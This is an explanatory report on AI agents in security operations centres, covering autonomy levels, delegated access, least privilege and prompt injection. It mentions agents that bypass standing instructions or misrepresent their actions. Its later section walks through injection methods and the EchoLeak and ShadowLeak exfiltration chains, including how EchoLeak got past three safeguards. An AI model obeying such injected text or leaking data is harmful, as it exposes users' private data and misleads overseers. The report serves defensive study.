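# AI agents in security operations and the risks for the employees who work with them

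## What agents do in a security team, and where employees stand

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates warnings and responds to attacks. Most SOCs now use artificial intelligence for some of this work, and a growing number use AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that pursue a goal by choosing and using tools, such as searching logs, sending mail or disabling an account. An agent may also act through the account of an employee in another department, or search that employee's login history and messages for signs of an attack.

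*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour among security analysts. Tier 1 analysts make the first check of an alert (an automatic warning), Tier 2 analysts investigate what Tier 1 passes on, and Tier 3 analysts look for intruders that no alert has caught. The analysts' central tool is a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from across the organisation and produces an alert when they match a detection rule. Triage means deciding whether an alert needs action, and a ticket is the record of the investigation.

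Nearly all alerts are harmless. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from true attacks. At that rate, even a good filter passes on mostly harmless alerts. Out of 10,000 alerts, a filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts will pass on about 100 harmless ones along with the single attack. Overloaded analysts suppress whole classes of alert or skim by severity score, so a careful attacker can go unnoticed. The main argument for using agents is that they could reduce this load.

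### One alert, worked by hand

This example is invented but ordinary. At 02:10 a SIEM rule flags a login to an accounting employee's account. The password was correct, but the login came from a country where she has never worked. The SIEM opens a ticket, and a Tier 1 analyst picks it up.

The analyst checks the employee's recent logins and sees that she signed in at the office the previous afternoon, which leaves just enough time for a flight. The analyst then looks up the internet address in a threat-intelligence database (a shared record of addresses and files that attackers have used) and checks whether the company issued the device. What the account did after the login matters most. A new rule forwarding her mail to an outside address would suggest theft, while opening her calendar would fit a business trip. If the evidence still fits both explanations, the analyst phones her.

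The analyst then either closes the ticket as harmless, or ends the account's open sessions, forces a new password and passes the case to Tier 2. In both cases the analyst writes down what the checks showed and why they led to that decision.

### The same alert with an agent

*The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) describes such agents as running in a loop in which the language model reasons about the task, selects an action, calls a tool, observes the result and updates its plan.

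1. The agent reads the ticket. Software places the ticket's text in the model's input, along with standing instructions and a list of the tools on offer.
2. It chooses a tool. The model writes a structured request, for instance a search for every login to this account in the past 30 days, and ordinary software runs the search.
3. It reads the result, which the software adds to the model's input.
4. It chooses again. An unfamiliar internet address might lead to a threat-intelligence lookup, and a hotel's address to the employee's calendar. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces a conclusion or reaches a limit that its operators set.
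5. It drafts a report with the evidence and a verdict.
6. It recommends an action to the analyst or, if it has the permissions, takes the action itself.

The repetition that makes the agent useful also lets an early mistake grow. Suppose the agent misreads a time zone and concludes that travel is the explanation. It then searches the calendar and skips the mailbox, so it never reads the forwarding rule. Vinay warns of such cascades, in which a wrong first hypothesis leads to a poor query, the query returns misleading output, and each round reinforces the error. Some designs use a separate verifier agent, which can catch unsupported claims. But if the verifier approves a mistake, the mistake spreads as a verified finding.

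A chatbot built on the same language model could explain the alert, but only from the text that someone pasted in. It could not search the logs to check its explanation. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, makes a similar distinction. Generative AI produces content for people to use or act on, whereas an agentic system plans and takes actions through other software, often towards a goal that its user has only loosely specified.

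An agent also differs from the automation that SOCs already had. For years they have run playbooks, fixed sequences of conditions and actions that an engineer writes in advance. A playbook for unusual logins might lock the account if the address is on a blocklist and open a ticket if it is not, and it treats identical logins the same way every time. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) points out that such rigid rules often fail to adapt to new patterns of attack. An agent can follow a lead that no engineer foresaw, but two runs on the same ticket may take different steps and reach different verdicts.

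### Access, approval and levels of autonomy

Steps 1 to 5 need only read access, which lets an agent look at data. Locking the account in step 6 needs write access, which lets it change data, settings or accounts. Agents often have broader write access than their task requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an agent that has wide write access so that it can install software patches. The same access lets it delete firewall logs if someone slips that request into a prompt. Specialists disagree about how much write access an agent should have, and these agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

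A second distinction is whether a person must approve an action before it happens (human in the loop) or watches the agent act and can intervene (human on the loop). Mohsin and colleagues combine access and approval in a five-level scale modelled on the engineering standard for self-driving cars. The levels apply to the 02:10 login as follows.

| Level | What the AI does | What the analyst does |
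|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Nothing | Searches the logs and locks the account by hand |
| 1, AI-assisted | Scores the alert and suggests a response | Investigates, decides and acts |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Prepares the account lock and waits | Approves or rejects the lock |
| 3, conditionally autonomous | Locks the account and flags uncertain or novel cases | Supervises and steps in on exceptions |
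| 4, fully autonomous | Handles the case from detection to report | Audits decisions afterwards and sets policy |

By the usual definitions, the human is in the loop at Level 2 and on the loop at Level 3. Mohsin and colleagues use these terms inconsistently. They put "Human-in-the-Loop" in the heading of Level 3 but describe analysts who only supervise, and elsewhere they count Level 2 as on the loop even though the system waits for approval. An employer therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone whether anyone approves an account lock before it takes effect.

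They also propose a formula for choosing the level:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is autonomy, C the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two λs are weights. Trust is itself a weighted average of how well the system explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is. With both weights at 0.5, trust at 0.5, and complexity and risk at 0.4 for an ordinary account, A comes to 0.8, which is Level 3. For the finance director's account, with complexity at 0.8 and risk at 1, A falls to 0.55, which is Level 2. (These inputs are made up; nobody has measured them.)

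The formula's direction is sensible, but it fails at extreme values. If trust reaches 1, autonomy reaches 1 whatever the risk, so a fully trusted agent could shut down a critical server as freely as it deletes spam. With both weights, complexity and risk at 1 and trust at 0, autonomy comes out at minus 1, which is below the bottom of the scale. Mohsin and colleagues also demonstrated their framework only in a simulated network, not in a working SOC. The levels are useful terms for describing autonomy, but security teams should not use the formula to set permissions.

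### What "teaming" adds

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) argued that levels of autonomy are an insufficient model for human-machine teams because they largely leave out how the members depend on one another. This objection applies to any such scale. The formula above defines human control as 1 − A, which treats each gain for the machine as an equal loss for the person. In practice, the agent and the analyst may each need to know what the other finds. While the agent searches the logs, the analyst may be on the phone to the employee. If the employee confirms that she is abroad, the agent should stop preparing the lock. If the agent finds a forwarding rule, the analyst needs to know at once, because the person on the phone may be the attacker.

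"Teaming" differs from tool use in implying this mutual dependence. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) names two conditions for teaming: people must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which draws on work with disaster-relief robots, sets out three conditions.

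- Observability: each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the task, the team and the surroundings, visible to the others.
- Predictability: each party's actions are regular enough that the others can rely on them in planning their own.
- Directability: each party can direct the others and take direction from them.

Present agents partly meet the first condition. Vinay explains that when an agent calls its tools through fixed formats, the system can record every call, its parameters and its result. An analyst can then reconstruct what the agent did, but it is harder to establish why. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn of murky decision-making and of AI systems that misrepresent their own actions. The record can also be more than a person can take in. Johnson and colleagues caution that too much information can be as big a problem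 as too little, and an analyst reading a log of forty tool calls at two in the morning could face that problem.

Predictability is the weakest point of AI agents in a security team. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) noted in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that making an agent more adaptable may make it less predictable. An agent's advantage over a playbook is that it can follow an unforeseen lead, but this freedom also prevents an analyst from knowing where it will look next. Fixed tool formats standardize the form of each request but do not ensure that the agent chooses the right one.

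Agents are considerably easier to direct than they were in 2004, since an analyst can now correct one in plain language and an administrator can withdraw its permissions. But they still misread ambiguous instructions and, according to the agencies' guidance, may bypass the standing instructions of the system they run in. Agents also need to direct people's attention to problems. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that silently compensated for ice on a wing until it neared its limits, so the crew took over late and unprepared. An analyst who inherits a ticket after thirty automated steps, with no signal of where the trouble began, is in much the same position. On this evidence, the agents SOCs have now are closer to tools that need supervision than to the teammates their designers are aiming for.

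### How far SOCs have got in 2026

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) sums up earlier research and reports that practitioners consistently see AI as augmenting their work, not as running on its own.

The broadest recent figures come from the training organisation SANS, but they concern AI in general. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow, while 43% use them without one. Uncustomised vendor products are the most common choice, used by 38% of respondents, while 20% build their own tools. SOC analysts are the largest single role in the sample (SANS, 2026), which is a strength because executives and practitioners answered some questions very differently. However, "AI or machine-learning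 tools" covers an anomaly detector from ten years ago as well as an agent that can lock accounts, so 79% is at best an upper limit on the share who use agents.

The use of AI agents themselves in SOCs grew 118% in a year, according to figures from SOC-CMM, a maturity model for security teams, reported by The Hacker News (2026) in an article with a vendor connection. Without a base figure, this could mean a rise from 3% to under 7% or from 20% to 44%. In the same data, about 10% of SOCs reported excellent value from their AI, 19% reported good value, and the other 71% reported some value or none. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a vendor's own survey, reports that 40% of 250 security leaders and practitioners run AI in their SOC and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. The 40% is about half the SANS figure, which shows how much the results depend on the question asked.

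Interviews give a better idea of what the tools do. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners who had already worked with language models. Many used the models for language tasks such as writing reports, but thought that using them for high-impact work such as incident analysis was not very feasible. They attributed the shortcomings more to human factors and their own SOCs' lack of readiness than to the models. Many still wanted to adopt the technology, citing competitive pressure, but their organisations rarely had the safeguards they recommended. Interviews with 25 volunteers cannot establish an adoption rate, but they do suggest that in the 02:10 case an agent is more likely to draft the report than to decide the verdict.

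Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only a small subset tested a system in production. Most relied on public benchmarks, simulations or limited data, so there is comparatively little evidence that such systems stay effective under the pressures of a real SOC.

### Three positions for an employee

The 02:10 login can put employees at risk in three ways. One risk is to the analyst who works with the agent. If the agent wrongly attributes the login to travel and the analyst closes the ticket, a thief keeps the account and the analyst is on record as having made the decision. Crowley considers analysts' trust in a tool the biggest AI risk in the SOC. The interviewed practitioners similarly said their worries had shifted from false alarms towards real attacks that nobody notices because a language model has dismissed them.

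The employee in the accounts department is in a different position because the agent is investigating her. To settle one alert, it may read her login history, location, calendar and mailbox rules. If it wrongly concludes that she or a thief is misusing the account, she may be locked out in the middle of a trip or have to explain herself to her manager. SOCs also deal with possible threats from insiders. In Crowley's survey, 27% of respondents said that a warning from human resources about someone's termination triggers a response from their team.

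The third position is that of someone who gives an agent access, and the employee with the strange login may be in it too. Suppose she had connected an assistant to her mailbox to sort invoices, and the assistant runs in a data centre abroad. The login would then have come from her own agent, using permission she gave it. The log shows her name and a valid sign-in, so the analyst has to work out whether she, her software or a thief was acting. Analysts can also give agents access, and one who lets an agent work through an administrator's account gives it far more power than anyone in the accounts department could.

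## Delegated authority: what an agent can reach when it acts for an employee

Delegated authority is the power to act that an agent holds because a person or organisation gave it access. Suppose an accounting employee connects an assistant to her mailbox to sort invoices. If the mail system offers only a single permission covering the whole mailbox, the assistant can also read her emails from human resources, send mail in her name and delete whatever it finds.

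- What the system permits: anything in the mailbox.
- What the organisation approved: perhaps reading supplier invoices.
- What the user meant: sort this month's invoices and leave everything else alone.

These limits usually coincide when she sorts the mail herself. She could forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, but she knows the company forbids it and she doesn't want to. The mail server enforces only the first limit, so an agent has to infer the other two. South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that a button click or a completed form gives conventional software a clear record of what the user wants. An agent may instead have to infer from a scanned invoice and a spoken remark how much authority the user has given it. An agent that stays within its permissions and company policy can still do something its user never intended, a separate problem called overreach.

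### A borrowed login or an identity of its own

An agent can use an employee's account or have an account of its own. Microsoft offers both options for the Phishing Triage Agent in its security software and recommends giving the agent a new identity.

A borrowed login works like this:

1. The employee signs in and agrees to give the agent access. The identity system issues a token, a piece of data that software presents in place of a password.
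2. The agent presents the token to the mail server or the payroll system, which checks what the employee may do. The agent can therefore reach whatever the token covers, up to everything she can reach. Microsoft's *Agents overview* describes the agent as inheriting the user's access and permissions while it is active.
3. The system logs the action under her name.

An agent with its own identity follows a different path:

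1. An administrator creates an account for the agent and grants it permissions. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) advises recording a named owner and an explicit purpose too.
2. The agent signs in as itself, and each system checks the agent's permissions. These may be narrower or wider than those of the person who gave it the task.
3. The log shows the agent's name, but not necessarily who asked for the action.

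An agent that uses a borrowed login leaves poorer evidence, as the 02:10 case showed. Many organizations seem to have trouble telling agents from people. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* takes its title from a finding in a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

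South recommends a token that names both the employee who delegated the authority and the agent using it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) had proposed a similar token for tasks of limited scope. Specialists disagree about how far existing standards already allow this. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that unmodified OAuth, the usual standard for giving one application access to another, pushes agents into replaying the user's token or using broad, permanent keys. South considers the current version of OAuth adequate for an agent that works inside one company while its user is present. Problems begin when the agent works unattended for days, serves several people at once or crosses into another company's systems.

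A token that names both the employee and the agent improves the log but does not reduce what the agent can do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which sets how much authority passes to the agent, and an employer needs both.

The two designs also behave differently when staff change jobs or leave. If the accounting employee transfers to payroll, an agent on her login immediately gains her new access and keeps any old access that IT forgets to remove. If she leaves, the company closes her account and the agent stops working once its tokens expire or the systems reject them, even if colleagues depend on it. An agent with its own identity keeps running with the same permissions, possibly without an owner. South therefore wants employers to manage agents much as they manage staff, with formal steps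 for creating them, changing their access, transferring their ownership and removing them. Cancelling the current tokens of an agent being removed isn't enough, because its registration and its trusted connections to other systems may remain. Where the agent has passed authority on to other agents, South describes cancelling that authority promptly along the whole chain as a largely unsolved problem.

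Giving an agent its own identity is better for most company work, because an investigator can see what the agent did and an administrator can shut it off without locking out an employee. The advantage of having the agent use an employee's login is that it cannot exceed that employee's authority, whereas an agent that serves fifty people from its own account usually has more access than most of them.

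### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority at the prompting of someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) takes the idea from a "nearly true story" at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and entered it as the file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

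Every check worked as designed. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used the customer's authority to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics, but it had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Making the compiler refuse the name of the billing file would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory, and refusing the whole directory would have blocked people with a right to use it. Tymshare then let programs choose explicitly between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

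Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not request it as the output file.

An AI agent in a security operations center (SOC) can give people information they aren't authorized to see. Suppose a contractor has no access to login records but can send questions to a triage agent that does. He asks where the finance director signed in last week, and the agent looks it up. The log system checks the agent's authority, but no system checks whether the contractor is allowed to see the answer. He gets it without stealing a password or hiding an instruction in a document.

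In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies describe a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent, and other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and sends carefully worded requests, which the agent carries out with its own privileges. The attacker can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent performed each action.

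In this hypothetical scenario, the compromised tool lets the attacker in, and the agent's excess authority determines how much damage follows. Better security for the tool would address only the first weakness. If the payment system also required proof that an authorised person had requested each payment, the attacker's requests would fail even though the agent had permission.

### How access grows

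Some agents have too much access from the first day. The agencies give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Other agents gain access gradually. For example, a SOC might set up an agent in January to read login records, add mailbox access in March for phishing cases, and let it lock accounts in June because the team is short of staff. The team has a reason for each addition, but nobody has a comparable reason to remove access. By then, a mistaken or manipulated agent can read an executive's mail and lock her out of her account, although no one decided it should be able to do both.

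Checking permissions only once, when the agent starts, makes this worse. The agencies describe a customer-support agent with a third-party scheduling component that receives broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on the stored "allow" decisions, the attacker can reach account-management functions that should have required a fresh check, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds. Even if the start-up decision was correct, it can become unsafe when a component is compromised, a task ends or an employee leaves.

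The agencies recommend checking every request centrally and using short-lived credentials for high-impact actions. These measures stop an agent from using withdrawn permissions, although not instantly, since systems may hold copies of a token and requests already under way may finish. They do not correct a permission that was too broad from the beginning. The procurement agent would pass a new check on every fraudulent payment if the check covered only the agent's own permissions.

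### How common excess access is

1Password, which sells access-management products, surveyed 1,000 full-time employees at US firms with at least 250 staff between 26 May and 3 June 2026. Half worked in IT or security and half were developers. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports that 71% said agents had access to sensitive data such as customer information, intellectual property and personnel data. At 41% of organisations, agents reached data they were not approved to access. Among the developers, 40% gave agents persistent access, which continues after the task is finished.

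1Password benefits from alarming results, and the answers are self-reported. Respondents may also not have known how much access agents had, because 71% reported gaps in seeing which agents were using credentials, and a third of the IT and security staff had no idea how many agents and other non-human accounts their company had. The survey could therefore understate or overstate excess access. It also questioned individuals, several of whom may work for the same company, so the 41% is not strictly a share of companies.

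Another widely repeated result comes from a chart that compares the types of data agents are allowed to access with the types they can access in practice. The chart doesn't show whether an agent that can open personnel files has ever done so. Atwell nevertheless writes that agents are accessing roughly twice as much as their employers approved, and Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that they "touched" twice as much.

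The survey does support the more modest conclusion that many technical staff believe their agents can reach more than anyone agreed to. One IT executive described an agent that drew on the wrong system because its permissions were too broad, and its reports were inaccurate for some time before anyone found the cause. The results also suggest why people leave access switched on. Short-lived access is safer, but someone has to renew it on time. When asked about non-human accounts in general, 38% of respondents reported outages or delays from problems such as expired or revoked credentials.

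### One question to a payroll agent

Suppose a payroll agent can read every salary in the company, and a manager asks it for the pay range of grade 6. The agent retrieves the names and salaries of the fourteen employees in that grade, then replies with the lowest and highest salaries and the names of the two people who earn them. The manager has no right to know what those two people earn. The agent disclosed it without exceeding its permissions, and no attacker was involved.

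The employer could try to prevent this in several places.

| Control | What reaches the language model | Effect on disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to read only the official pay scale | The lower and upper limits of the grade | Prevents it |
| Software filter between the payroll database and the model | Two figures that the filter calculates from the salaries | Prevents it if no other route to the salaries exists and the grade is large enough |
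| Software filter on the finished reply | All fourteen names and salaries | Makes it less likely |
| Rule in the prompt against revealing salaries | All fourteen names and salaries | Makes it less likely |

A narrow permission is the strongest control because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can misuse a credential that the agent never received, however capable or evasive the agent is. But a narrow permission can still cover the wrong data. If it lets the agent read the actual lowest and highest salaries in grade 6, and only two people are in that grade, the salary range reveals what both of them earn.

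A filter protects personal details better if it acts before the model reads them. South describes software that masks such details before a model receives them, so the model cannot reveal them. A filter on the reply acts after the model has read everything. It may catch names and still pass "your newest team member is the lowest paid, at 41,200". It also checks only the reply, so an agent that can send mail could still disclose the details by email.

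The rule in the prompt is the weakest of these controls. The model will probably follow it most of the time, but agents may bypass standing instructions. If an employer relies on the prompt alone, the agent can disclose salaries despite the rule. The agencies still recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules as one layer among several, alongside hard limits that the agent cannot override.

If the agent serves many people, what it should reveal also depends on who is asking. South advises matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will receive its output. The head of pay may be entitled to see all fourteen salaries. A token that names both her and the agent lets the payroll system treat her request differently from the manager's.

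### Does least privilege already solve this?

An existing rule seems sufficient for the payroll case. Security specialists have endorsed least privilege, the rule of giving a person or program only the access that its task requires, since the 1970s. When an agent has a fixed job, such as answering questions about the pay scale, employers can largely address the concern about its access by applying this rule.

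The right access is harder to set for a general-purpose agent, because its next task may need different access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can open. Summarising the open problem reports in one repository takes only two read-only tools. A token limited to those two would be safer, but it would not be enough if the user next asked the assistant to repair a faulty build, which requires changing code. The employer can either grant too much access in advance or have the agent stop and ask for each extension, which tires the people who approve the requests.

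Organisations rarely achieve least privilege even for simpler software. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. Agents also do not reliably choose the tool with fewer privileges. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests covering 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a less privileged one would have been enough.

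One way to limit an agent's reach is to set its permissions separately for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* points out that employers settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's access for each piece of work. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and calculate which permissions the task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting agent identity.

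The calculation depends on an accurate description of the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. Suppose the manager asks whether grade 6 pay is fair. The agent might need individual salaries, length of service, performance ratings or the sex of each employee, and it may not be clear which until the agent has looked at some of them. Software that sets the permission beforehand has to estimate what the agent will need. It may grant too little access for the agent to answer, or give it all fourteen people's records when two columns could have been enough.

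Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise that they call elastic least privilege. The agent starts with little access and borrows more for a limited time, paying from a budget that refills slowly. Some combinations are off limits at any price. The main one is untrusted material, sensitive data and a channel to the outside within the same session, since together they would let an attacker's text carry private data out. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is

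cost = W / (1 − φ)

where W is the total weight of the extra permissions (1 for reading, 3 for writing) and φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already contains. An agent that has read public problem reports has taken in untrusted material, so φ is 1/3 and reading code costs 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write to a public repository opens an outside channel. This raises φ to 2/3 and W to 4, so the price becomes 12. In their example, an agent that reads for six minutes and then holds write access as well for six more spends 93 units, surcharge included. Requesting both for twenty minutes at the outset would cost 240.

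Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which text in a problem report instructs the agent to collect private code and publish it. Their rule against combining these actions blocks publication however much budget remains, but the agent still has read access to eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each. These numbers come from a short simulation with invented settings, and nobody has yet shown that language models would respond to the prices. The researchers also acknowledge that a time limit restricts exposure more than harm, because a disclosure can take seconds. They would forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each use.

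Reviewing permissions one at a time can also miss indirect routes to data. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) notes that an agent may lack access to sensitive data but still have the power to approve someone else's access. A help-desk agent that cannot open the payroll system but can grant temporary access to it would pass an ordinary review, because its own permissions look harmless. The same problem arises when agents hand work to one another, because what each agent can reach depends partly on what it can get the others to do.

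Least privilege is therefore still the right rule, but an employer can fully apply it only to jobs that can be described in advance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) offers a workable approach, with standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and permissions that vary with the risk for high-stakes ones. The payroll agent could then read the pay scale at any time. For it to examine whether grade 6 pay is fair, someone in human resources would have to grant it temporary access to the salaries, and its findings should go only to people entitled to see those salaries.

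## Hidden instructions and false evidence in what an agent reads

Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but an outsider may still influence how the agent uses that access. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The material may be an email, a web page, a shared document or a line in a log. An attacker who can get text in front of the agent can attempt this without a password. In 1Password's survey, 47% of developers said they had seen an agent follow hidden instructions, although that figure doesn't measure how often this caused harm.

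### Why a language model follows a stranger's text

Suppose the accounting employee asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's mail. Software combines the developer's standing instructions, her request and the text of the emails into one input for the language model. Labels may mark where each part begins, but the labels are text too. Because the model receives instructions and emails in the same input, a sentence in a stranger's email can have the same effect as a sentence from the employee. Training can make the model more likely to ignore the stranger's sentence, but not reliably so.

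Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, contrast hidden instructions with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by checking, for example, that a date field contains only a date. No comparable check exists for email, because ordinary business mail is full of instructions ("please send me the March invoices") and a filter has no certain way to identify the ones the sender meant for the agent.

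Phishing deceives a person into clicking a link or giving away a password. Malware is harmful code that often gets in through a programming flaw the vendor can repair. Prompt injection can succeed without deceiving anyone or exploiting such a flaw. An attacker can also combine all three. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a phishing email containing instructions for the agent that monitors the mailbox. The agent then downloads malware, which makes it a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own authority.

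### Security logs as a way in

An attacker who targets an office assistant has to get text into something the assistant will later open. In a SOC, the attack itself puts text into the logs the agent reads. When someone probes a company's website, the server records the address they requested, their browser's description of itself and the usernames they tried. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that the attacker chooses all of these, so a single request can carry both the intrusion and an instruction to ignore it. A SOC cannot keep its agent away from hostile material, because the agent's job is to examine it.

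The researchers tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with synthetic logs. The model had to label log entries as harmless or malicious, summarise them, or recommend a response. In each test they planted text in 120 malicious entries. They tried four kinds of text: a plain order to disregard earlier instructions, a false claim to speak for the security team, formatting that imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict, and instructions disguised as encoded data.

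The plain order never worked when the model was labelling entries. The researchers' simulation, based on earlier studies, had predicted a 92% success rate, so older results are a poor guide to which attacks still matter. False claims of authority worked much better, leading the model to label 68% of malicious entries harmless when no defence was in place. Imitation formatting spoiled 96% of summaries. In these summaries, the model rarely called the attack harmless outright. It usually left the attack out, played it down or wrote that nobody needed to act, so a monitoring system that looked only for a "harmless" label would have missed these cases.

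Pandey and Bhujang then added defences. One marked each log field and told the model that its contents were untrusted. Another added a filter for suspicious phrases, and a third combined the marking with a fixed set of permitted answers. Across all attacks and tasks, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. But these averages include two kinds of attack that almost always failed, which a competent attacker would not use. The following table therefore shows only the most successful attack in each case.

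| Task | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and phrase filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the entry | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise it | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

On this measure, the defence with the best average still fails about a third of the time on two of the three tasks. For labelling, marking the fields worked better alone than in combination with fixed answers. A fixed set of answers controls what the model can write, but the model has already read the false claim by then. (The margins of error are 7 to 9 points, so the difference between 17% and 22% may be chance.)

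The experiment covers one older model that had no tools, and the attackers could not see the result and try again. A newer model might resist better. A successful attacker could gain more from an agent that can search mailboxes or lock accounts.

### EchoLeak

The best-known workplace case involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could make it leak data by sending one email. The email had no malicious attachment and looked like ordinary business correspondence.

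According to Reddy and Gujral, the attack then went as follows.

1. The email sat in the employee's mailbox until she asked Copilot a work question.
2. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. Following the instructions in the email, Copilot put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically. The request carried the details to the attacker's server.

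Anything Copilot could retrieve for that employee was at risk, including her email and the files she had permission to open. She did not have to click anything, and at most she would have seen what looked like a broken image. The email also contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email as a source.

Microsoft had three safeguards against this kind of attack, and the researchers got past all of them. A classifier for injected instructions missed an email phrased as a request to its human reader. A filter for outside links didn't remove links written in an unusual format. The software loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch pages from anywhere.

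Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. *EchoLeak* calls this the first real-world exploit of its kind. It worked on a commercial product, but Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used it against a customer. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

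The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a related attack which targeted ChatGPT's research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages, add what it found to a web address, and visit that address. The researchers reported that the attack worked in all their repeated controlled tests. The agent made the request from the provider's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network might have seen no trace of the leak.

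For SOCs, the best evidence from 2026 comes from experiments, and it cannot establish how often attackers try this or succeed.

### Seventy-two routes out

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Parkinson and colleagues' budget scheme forbids combining all three within one session.

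The number of possible routes is a simple product. Take an agent with 3 untrusted inputs (incoming mail, web pages and log fields), 6 sensitive sources (mail archives, calendars, personnel files, customer records, contracts and passwords) and 4 outward channels (sending mail, requesting web pages, posting to a shared ticket system and loading images in its answers). If any input can influence what the agent does with any source and any channel, there are

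3 × 6 × 4 = 72

routes by which data could leave. Blocking one outward channel leaves 54. Removing one item from each group leaves 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, which is a large reduction, but an attacker needs only one route that works. Removing all four outward channels leaves none, and so does removing all the untrusted inputs or all the sensitive sources. This is why some designs deny an agent one of the three conditions completely.

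- An agent that summarises public threat reports can browse the web and send mail if it has no access to company data.
- An agent that answers questions about the official pay scale can work from documents that only human resources can edit.
- An agent that has to read both hostile email and confidential files can work without any way to send data out.

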